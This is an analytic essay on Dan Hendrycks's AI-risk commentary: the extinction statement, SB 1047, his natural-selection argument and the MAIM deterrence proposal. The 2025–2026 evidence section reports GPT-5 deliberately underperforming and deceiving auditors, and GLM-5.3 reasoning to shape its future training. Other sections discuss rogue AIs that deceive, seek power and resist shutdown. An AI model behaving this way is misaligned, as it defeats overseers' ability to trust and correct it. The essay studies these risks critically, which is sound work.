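# Dan Hendrycks's op-eds, interviews and media commentary on AI risk

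## Hendrycks, the 2023 extinction statement and the California AI bill

Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit he co-founded after earning a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Outside the field, he is best known for the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published in May 2023 that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has argued for the idea behind it ever since in interviews and op-eds. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* page lists three of the op-eds: a Darwinian argument for worrying about AI (May 2023), a defence of a California AI safety bill (August 2024), and a warning about superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (March 2025).

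Hendrycks made his name with technical work. In a neural network, an activation function determines how much of its input each unit passes on. A common choice in 2016, the ReLU, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which leaves a sharp corner at zero. Hendrycks, then an undergraduate, smoothed the corner by multiplying the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a short biography from a training programme for safety researchers, calls the resulting function, the GELU, the most-used activation in state-of-the-art models. He also helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years to compare language models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, a 2024 podcast interview, he said he wrote the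 GELU paper to show he could do ordinary research before turning to safety. He also said people in deep learning keep whatever performs well because the underlying reasons are "largely inaccessible". Holding this view about even a one-line formula gives him some reason to distrust promises about how a whole system will behave.

Hendrycks's ties to AI companies have drawn criticism. In 2021 he predicted on a forum that Elon Musk would go back to building AI in 2023. When reports of a new Musk company appeared, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that it would intensify competition and leave less time for safety. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee of that company, xAI, to ask how it planned to handle safety, and the exchange led to a job as its safety adviser. Peters and Roth (2023) reported the appointment that July in *Dan Hendrycks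 appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. He took one dollar a year and no equity, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page for a Singapore conference, still listed those terms in April 2025. By November 2024 he was also advising Scale AI, which labels training data for other companies. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him describing the pay as "$12 a year instead of $1".

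Hendrycks told TIME that Musk's resources would make xAI a top company anyway, and that he would rather be there advising on safety. His token salary is a good answer to a charge of greed, but it does less to address the worry in his own newsletter, since a respected adviser can also make a new competitor look safer than it is.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, it declares "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, on a level with dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its preamble gives two aims: to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet because each assumes that colleagues aren't worried, and a public list of names corrects that assumption.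 Hendrycks described the statement to the New York Times in the same way. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that he called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of "doomers" were worried.

The statement was short because of a lesson learned two months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few were from the leading laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked drily that the 22-word statement hardly had more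 nuance, though it did drop the call for a pause. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

The statement succeeded in attracting prominent signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed by the day of release, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. Musk's name was also missing. Roose counted more than 350 signatories at the launch, and TIME's profile later that year put the number above 500, including professors at Chinese universities.

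The list of signatories proves less than the headlines suggested, because signing committed no one to a probability, date or remedy. Altman, who wanted government licences for large models and went on building them, could sign the same sentence as a professor who wanted the building to stop. The list is strong evidence that many experts think the danger deserves attention, but it reveals little about how large they think the danger is. Roose noted that it was odd for executives to warn of a technology they were racing to build. He also reported the sceptics' view that AI was too immature to pose an existential threat and that biased or wrong answers mattered more for now.

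In the press release, Hendrycks said the world needed the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. He also said it should set up institutions early, because nobody had been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. These comparisons are arguments for preparing, but they don't explain how an AI system would come to kill everyone.

### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) addressed that question within weeks. The paper is written for a general audience, with invented stories and a retelling of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it groups the dangers by cause.

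| Source | Kind of cause | Examples | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, AI agents released on purpose, mass surveillance | Biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Structural | Autonomous weapons, automated cyberwarfare, companies that put profit before safety | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
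| Organisational risks | Accidental | Leaked or stolen models, managers who suppress warnings | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or deceive | Research on how to keep AI controllable |

The argument about bioterrorism is the most concrete. The three cite an estimate that some 30,000 people have the training and access to create a new pathogen, and the price of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months. They treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skill and the technology, so an AI assistant that raised that number a hundredfold would raise the risk a hundredfold. That assumption holds only if missing knowledge is what stops would-be attackers, and if the newly skilled are about as likely to attack as those who already had the skill. Their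 best evidence on design comes from 2022, when researchers took an AI built to find harmless drug molecules and rewarded it for toxicity instead. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. That is alarming, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could make the molecules.

An AI race can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Each company or army may prefer to go slowly but still deploy an unsafe system because it expects its rival to. Hendrycks and colleagues add that over the long run such competition could work like natural selection among AIs, an argument Hendrycks had already made in TIME. Accidents can happen without competition too, and the examples here are Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster. With rogue AIs, the danger comes from the system itself. In "proxy gaming", for instance, designers give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it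 maximizes the stand-in at the expense of the real aim. The system may also drift from its original goals, or appear to be under control when it is not.

The three acknowledge that some of their remedies conflict. Keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands makes bioterrorism harder, but it also makes tyranny easier, because a government with AI surveillance would no longer need millions of willing officials and an AI can't die as a dictator does. They ask for a balance between access and control but can't say exactly where it lies. This is probably the hardest problem in the paper, and much of what Hendrycks has since proposed faces it too.

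He used the scheme in his interviews too. His 2023 conversation with the Future of Life Institute follows it almost in order: bioengineering and autocracy, corporate and military races, safety inside organisations, and rogue AI. The rogue-AI topics take about 35 minutes and the races about 14, according to the episode's timestamps, although he told TIME the same year that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor". The interviewer also shapes an episode, so the time spent on each topic is a poor guide to his priorities.

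The Cognitive Revolution interview a year later was more technical. Its host, Nathan Labenz, summed up the outlook as "defense in depth", which means stacking several imperfect safeguards because nobody knows which will hold. Two of the safeguards they discussed were Hendrycks's own work. "Circuit breakers" build refusals deeper into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and tamper-resistant training makes it harder for people who download a model to remove its refusals. Hendrycks also expected systems to keep getting smarter as they were trained with more computing power, because his group had found a correlation of roughly 95% between training compute and benchmark scores across models with published weights. He acknowledged that a shortage of text to train on might stop the trend.

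In the TIME profile, Hendrycks said he expected militaries to enter an AI arms race without strong international coordination, and he gave such a race an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. He added that he would have to work for 20 years at most, because by then AI would have automated his job or everyone would be dead.

Jeffries, a critic of the California bill, attributed a flat 80% to Hendrycks in 2024, leaving out the condition that an arms race happens. The overall risk also depends on how likely the race is and on the chance of catastrophe without it. If, purely for illustration, the first is 50% and the second 10%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. It approaches 80% only if the race is nearly certain or catastrophe is nearly as likely without it. Neither the conditional figure nor the flat one is backed by a calculation,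 and it seems best to read the 80% as a measure of how much he fears military competition.

### SB 1047

The California bill gave Hendrycks a chance to turn his warnings into law. State senator Scott Wiener, who had asked CAIS for help, introduced it in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. CAIS's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, became a co-sponsor. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, names the other two co-sponsors as Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

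The bill would have required companies that train the most advanced models to test them for hazards, build in safeguards, keep the ability to shut them down and protect whistleblowers. It aimed to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, engineered viruses and other causes of mass casualties. Early versions would also have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the division and to limit civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. On 15 August Wiener amended the bill in response to industry advice. The amended version replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

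Twelve days later, in the week when the Assembly was due to vote, TIME published Hendrycks's op-ed *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, which its author page lists as *In Support of California's AI Bill*. Hendrycks argued from the interests of the industry and did not mention extinction. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators overhauled the safety rules, reactors became more expensive to run, and nuclear power stopped expanding for 30 years while the country burned more coal, oil and gas. He argued that one disaster could do the same to AI, so measures that make a disaster less likely are good for AI companies too. His other example was social media. In 2010, 67% of American users thought its effect was mostly positive, but by the time he wrote, 64% of Americans viewed it negatively.

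Hendrycks's opponents could also use his nuclear story as a warning against regulators. He says the accident hurt the industry through the regulation that followed, and he concedes that nobody knows whether stricter rules would have prevented the accident. He also has to assume that light rules now will head off heavy rules later, which depends on the light rules preventing an accident.

Two other claims in the op-ed are weaker than they look. Hendrycks wrote that developers need not fear liability if the risks are imaginary, but testing and paperwork cost money whether or not the danger is real. He also wrote that people "focused on distant future scenarios" had not drafted the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the help it had from the organisation behind the extinction statement, though he did disclose that help. He also described explaining the bill to Musk days before Musk endorsed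 it, but did not mention that he advised Musk's AI company.

Opponents such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li said the bill would stifle innovation. TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), an op-ed published two days after Hendrycks's, called enactment "a grave mistake". Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li and called the bill a "light touch" first step. Some opponents objected to provisions the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists false accounts of its perjury clause, its shutdown requirement and the range of developers it covered. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, reminded the governor that the bill would not set up a licensing system.

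A better objection, made in a Financial Times editorial, was that the federal government should set such rules. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) replied that Congress was stuck and the states could not wait. The bill's backers also feared that a second Trump presidency would undo existing federal efforts, according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024), though Hendrycks himself called AI risk a bipartisan issue.

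### The Gray Swan complaint

Hendrycks also faced criticism over his financial interests. On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, pointed out that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that had launched publicly that week. The bill, as it then stood, required outside audits of large models. Hendrycks had testified for it on 2 July, and CAIS's lobbying arm had, in the publication's view, written it "in all but name". He might therefore profit from a market he was helping to create.

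Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which check whether a company did what it said it did, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Pirate Wires was unpersuaded, arguing that an auditor would need test data to check and that a Gray Swan product could supply it. It also quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, on who wrote the bill. Calvin had said in May that his group gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

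Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Pirate Wires's complaint was reasonable at the time, because Hendrycks had campaigned for the bill while holding shares in a firm that might have gained from it. The distinction between kinds of audit did not remove that possibility. There is no evidence that he shaped the bill for profit, and he had announced that he was giving up the shares before he wrote for TIME in August.

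### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047, which Hendrycks backed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later, almost three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* describes as "relatively light touch transparency legislation". Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, a provision carried over from SB 1047. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards and a way to shut a model down.

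## The argument from natural selection in TIME, 2023

The Statement on AI Risk did not explain how the danger it described would come about. Hendrycks (2023) offered one explanation in TIME a day later, on 31 May 2023. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, he argued that competition will favor the AIs that are best at spreading, whether or not they are good for people. He had set out the full case that March in a long paper for a general audience, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He also made the argument in a podcast interview of more than two hours, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans*.

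The essay begins with a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases, but it soon does these jobs better than the staff, so the executive lets it run the inbox and spend from the company's bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less often. The executive then gives it open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Firms that restrict their AIs fall behind, which pushes the executive to hand over more, until the executive's job is largely nominal and autonomous AI corporations run the economy. Hendrycks expects nations to face the same pressure.

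No one in this scenario is especially reckless, and the AI doesn't plot. The argument depends on the claim that companies which resist the trend "don't stand a chance". That claim is true if supervision costs more than the errors it prevents. This seems likely for drafting emails and much less certain for spending the company's money.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and propagate at different rates depending on those characteristics. These conditions don't require DNA, which Hendrycks illustrates with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology, so the successful design spread even to a rival.

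He thinks AI clearly meets all three conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want them tuned differently. Developers copy, adjust or imitate earlier models, and even when they train one from scratch they reuse old architectures and data. Customers adopt some systems and drop others. A system's "fitness" here means only how widely it spreads.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. This gives some independent support for the inheritance condition, but its help to Hendrycks is limited because later models could also inherit restraint.

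In TIME, Hendrycks uses recommendation algorithms as his example. Social media platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. Platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose out to those that do. The example is well chosen because people made all these decisions, and the result still harmed many of them.

Hendrycks adds that AIs could evolve faster than fruit flies, which scientists have seen change meaningfully in fewer than ten generations. In the paper he imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. That would require AIs that copy and edit themselves, since human developers take months to produce a new generation of leading models.

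### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks gives three reasons for worry: AIs are becoming hard to steer, selection favours selfish behaviour, and selection also favours AIs that are hard to switch off.

The paper's best evidence on steering AI comes from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and could master Go as well, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Developers gave up transparency for performance, and Hendrycks expects them to keep doing so.

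Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases an individual's own propagation, often at the expense of others. It requires neither malice nor sentience. A lion that kills another male's cubs has more offspring of its own, so the trait spreads even though the lion doesn't understand genetics. Similarly, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. Hendrycks and colleagues also count as selfish an AI that helps people build more capable but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control.

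The argument depends on this definition, which is so wide that it covers power looms, since they spread by displacing weavers. It is therefore easy to show that selection will favour AIs that are selfish in this sense, but a separate argument is needed to show that it will favour the more frightening kind of selfishness, which involves deceiving people and seizing power. Hendrycks partly supplies one by arguing that a business that can steal trade secrets without getting caught will tend to beat one that never would, and that the same should hold for AIs working on behalf of businesses. In an appendix, though, he concedes that selfishness doesn't entail power-seeking or even self-preservation. An agent might spread its traits better by giving resources to its copies, or by sacrificing itself for them.

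His argument about the off switch avoids most of this trouble. Suppose a company has two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and one that its daily operations depend on. The second is more likely to be running in ten years, whatever goals either AI has. Companies keep old payroll software for the same reason, but they might also come to depend in this way on an AI that makes plans, which payroll software doesn't do.

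### Cooperation and remedies

Animals also help one another, and Hendrycks spends much of the paper on why AIs might not help people in the same way. Reciprocity works only while the other side has something to offer, and humans would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Group selection favors groups that work well together, but a group of only AIs would outperform one slowed down by people.

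Under Hamilton's rule, the formula for kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads when r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Between humans and AIs, r is close to zero, so the inequality fails for almost any cost. Hendrycks misstates the inequality in his paper, but his argument depends on the version given here. He remarks that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

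Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning by very intelligent AIs would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He says it would be foolish to bet on all three, though he doesn't claim that any of them is false.

He proposes remedies for individual AIs and for groups of them. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them. Many AIs could band together with humans against any single AI that tried to dominate, an arrangement he calls a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. He admits that this would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and that the members might collude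 against humans.

The paper closes with three recommendations: fund safety research, avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, and have companies and countries cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". In TIME, Hendrycks asked more modestly for early regulation and government money for safety research. Only ending competition would remove the cause he describes, but it is the hardest recommendation to carry out because, by his own argument, each competitor would want to stop cooperating.

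### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to test the argument. They are purely an illustration and don't come from Hendrycks.

Suppose a less restrained AI has 5% of a market, so the ratio of its share to everyone else's is 5 to 95, or 1/19. Because it takes shortcuts that its rivals won't, this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 with each round of product releases, reaching 1.2ⁿ/19 after n rounds. The AI holds more than half the market once 1.2ⁿ exceeds 19, which first happens in round 17. Its share grows by less than one percentage point in the first round and about 4.5 in the seventeenth, so its rise would be easy to miss at the start.

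If buyers or regulators penalise the lack of restraint, multiplying the AI's odds by 0.8 each round, the net factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the AI slowly disappears. If they notice it only every other round, the AI's odds keep growing.

| Round | Share with no penalty | Share with a penalty every round | Share with a penalty every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 25% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
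| 20 | 67% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 30 | 93% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 40 | 99% | 1.0% | 47% |

The AIs in every column meet all three of Lewontin's conditions because they differ, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. But the less restrained AI takes over in the first case and dwindles in the second.

The mathematics Hendrycks cites leads to the same conclusion. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. When copying is faithful, it reduces to

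Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is success at spreading, and a bar marks an average. Let z be 1 for the less restrained AI and 0 for the others. With no penalty, the covariance in the first round is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.0095 and average success is 1.01, so the AI's share rises by about 0.94 percentage points. With the penalty, the 0.2 becomes −0.04 and the share falls. Lewontin's conditions ensure that the trait and success are related, but they leave open whether the relation is positive or negative.

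Strong selection can still favour restraint, which is a problem for one of Hendrycks's stronger claims. In his 2024 lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he describes the risk as "a question of degree", determined by how much competition and variation there is and how quickly AIs adapt. He contrasts this with other arguments about AI risk, in which the hazard might never emerge.

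### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for something like this calculation soon after the paper came out. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model in which people, at least for a while, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and can use contracts that reward an AI for serving their interests, as employers do with staff. Most people, he argued, don't try to hire ruthless assistants.

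Hendrycks doesn't seem to have published a reply, but his paper supports a decent answer to the point about pleasing people, which is that an AI can spread by only *appearing* useful. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true, so they reward flattery or error where those people are wrong. Pleasing the customer might therefore push the factor in the example up or down. On contracts, economists rarely model an agent far more intelligent than its employer, and monitoring gets harder as the work gets more complex.

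These answers show that Cowen's two forces may be weaker than he hoped, but not how strong either one is, so his main complaint stands. Hendrycks has a plausible account of what could make the factor larger than 1, but he gives no estimate showing that it is.

### Breeding or blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar objection from biology. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from reproducing, and most dogs are now friendly. Selfishness usually results from *blind* selection, where nobody is choosing. They call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is domesticated, since developers decide which models to build and release. They add that domesticated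 AI can still be dangerous, because an army could breed AIs to be lethal, as some people have bred dogs to fight.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in his appendix. He argues that people who nominally control AI often choose under pressure and pick what keeps them competitive, so the selection might as well be natural. In a hypothetical war, for example, leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AIs if the alternative was certain defeat. He also notes that it may be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the systems that have it.

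This reply is good but limited, because competition doesn't always reward bad traits. Dog breeders compete for customers and still sell friendly dogs. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Hendrycks uses the same industry to argue for regulation, citing a 95% fall in American commercial aviation deaths over 20 years.

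Who suffers from the fault probably matters most. Passengers have good reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash, but a company whose AI quietly deceives a regulator on its behalf has no such reason to replace it, and users of addictive apps keep coming back. Consumer choice should penalise AIs that harm their own users, but preventing harm to everyone else requires regulation or liability. Hendrycks's case is therefore strongest for military AI and for misconduct that profits the buyer.

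In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the critique, Boudry (2025) argues that even hostile states don't want AIs that might turn on their makers. He is surely right, though the leaders in Hendrycks's war story don't want such AIs either. Boudry also mentions that some chatbots became so cautious that customers complained they were boring. He offers this as a sign of successful domestication, but it also suggests that buyers sometimes penalise restraint.

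Deception complicates matters further because buyers and regulators can only penalise what they detect. In the worked example, catching the less restrained AI in four rounds out of five isn't quite enough to make it shrink. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument risks assuming its conclusion. This seems to overlook that selection only needs a few such AIs to arise by chance or through flawed training, after which they could spread. Their stronger objection is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. Developers can also retrain a model between rounds, which dog breeders can't do. In the example, correcting one in six of the less restrained AIs each round would be enough to stop their growth.

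Boudry and Friederich are closer to Hendrycks on AIs that escape human control. They accept that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without supervision, could evolve the traits he fears. But they doubt that self-improving AIs would do so by default, since such systems could plan their own development. Hendrycks's paper suggests an answer: if many AIs can edit their own values, those that come to value their own spread above everything else will outcompete the rest. Each AI may be able to plan its own development without any of them controlling how the population evolves. This competitive pressure would not apply to a single dominant AI.

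### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have found models that act or reason as if to protect themselves from modification. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose to keep its capabilities and pursue a long-term goal. The model also gave auditors false measurements and broke explicit promises. But it deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and its behavior depended strongly on the goals testers gave it. The deception lends some support to Hendrycks, but Boudry and Friederich would expect the decline from o3 if developers were breeding deception out of their models.

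In October 2026, two of the company's researchers, Højmark and Newman, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions could shape later models. For instance, it might reject a bad action because training could reinforce it. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

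This reasoning is relevant to Hendrycks's worry that AIs could hide their selfishness from tests, but it doesn't show that such AIs win customers. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit arose during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning is a kind of selection, but it acts on behaviours inside one developer's training run, while Hendrycks's argument concerns which finished systems spread through an economy.

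Researchers have begun to build quantitative models of selection within training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published on 3 December 2026, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It resembles what Cowen asked for and could help explain how less restrained AIs arise. The training studies don't test Hendrycks's claim about markets, which would take a study of whether less restrained AIs gain users faster than more restrained ones of similar price and ability.

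## The comparison with nuclear deterrence, 2025

In 2023 Hendrycks hoped that companies and countries would cooperate to end the competition he believed selects for dangerous AIs. Two years later he took the rivalry between the United States and China as given and looked for a way to make it less dangerous. He and Eric Schmidt proposed one on 6 March 2025 in a TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. It summarises a paper they had released that week with Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which Hendrycks advised.

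The op-ed compares AI with the atomic bomb. America's monopoly on the bomb lasted about four years, until Soviet scientists caught up. The two sides then settled into mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither could attack without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect a similar standoff over AI, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it may decide not to try.

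They ask American readers to imagine that Beijing is about to get there first. In that case, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do the same if the positions were reversed. The example suits an American audience because it makes Chinese sabotage look like ordinary prudence.

### Why a rival would act

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could turn one state's small lead over its rivals into a very large one. In their example, a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.

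Superintelligence would also speed up every kind of weapons research. Some of the resulting weapons, such as a cyberweapon that disables a country's infrastructure, would give a state great power over others but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others would undermine deterrence by letting a state locate every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile fired in retaliation, so that it no longer needed to fear a nuclear response.

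The developer might instead lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start recursive self-improvement at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". The most persuasive part of the paper is its argument that a rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. A promise of good intentions would not remove both fears.

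Their historical evidence is less helpful to them. They point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* include that rivals might steal the leading models and that some nuclear forces would probably survive. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives the first, that China would expect to be disempowered, about a 70% chance of being true. If each claim had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be about a third.

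That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at CAIS, answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AIs do the research, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. They seem right about what states should worry about, though states often fail to act on such worries.

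### How the threat is supposed to work

The forms of sabotage rise in severity. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project and might then interfere with it covertly so that the finished model performs poorly. It would then move to open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply, followed by physical strikes. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

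They also think a project couldn't protect itself. Burying a large datacentre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get at it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

For these reasons the three call MAIM "the default regime", meaning that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. For it to be stable, they argue, each side must also know that the other is able and willing to do so, and must recognise a limited attack as limited. Projects must stay vulnerable, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers open to retaliation. States also need to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that runs a chatbot, perhaps through inspections by AIs that report only whether a site complies.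 Datacentres should be far from cities, so that attacks on them don't harm city residents.

The three reject two alternatives. They argue that a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024, would, they say, be visible from space and provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

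They intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope growing wealth will ease tensions until the powers can develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare themselves to analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. This is only partly convincing, because they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and in TIME Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that America must make clear that rival projects aiming at superintelligence "will provoke retaliation". They are recommending the threat, even if they hope nobody has to carry it out.

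### When an attempt would pay

A simple calculation shows how effective the sabotage would have to be. The figures are hypothetical and do not come from Hendrycks or his critics.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged project costs it 20, and holding back costs nothing. If p is the chance of escaping sabotage, the expected value of an attempt is

100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

This is positive when p is greater than 1/6. Rivals would therefore have to stop at least five attempts in six to make trying a bad bet.

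The result depends heavily on how much a state loses if its attempt fails. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a sabotaged state loses 5 instead of 20, an attempt is worth making whenever the chance of escaping sabotage exceeds about 5%.

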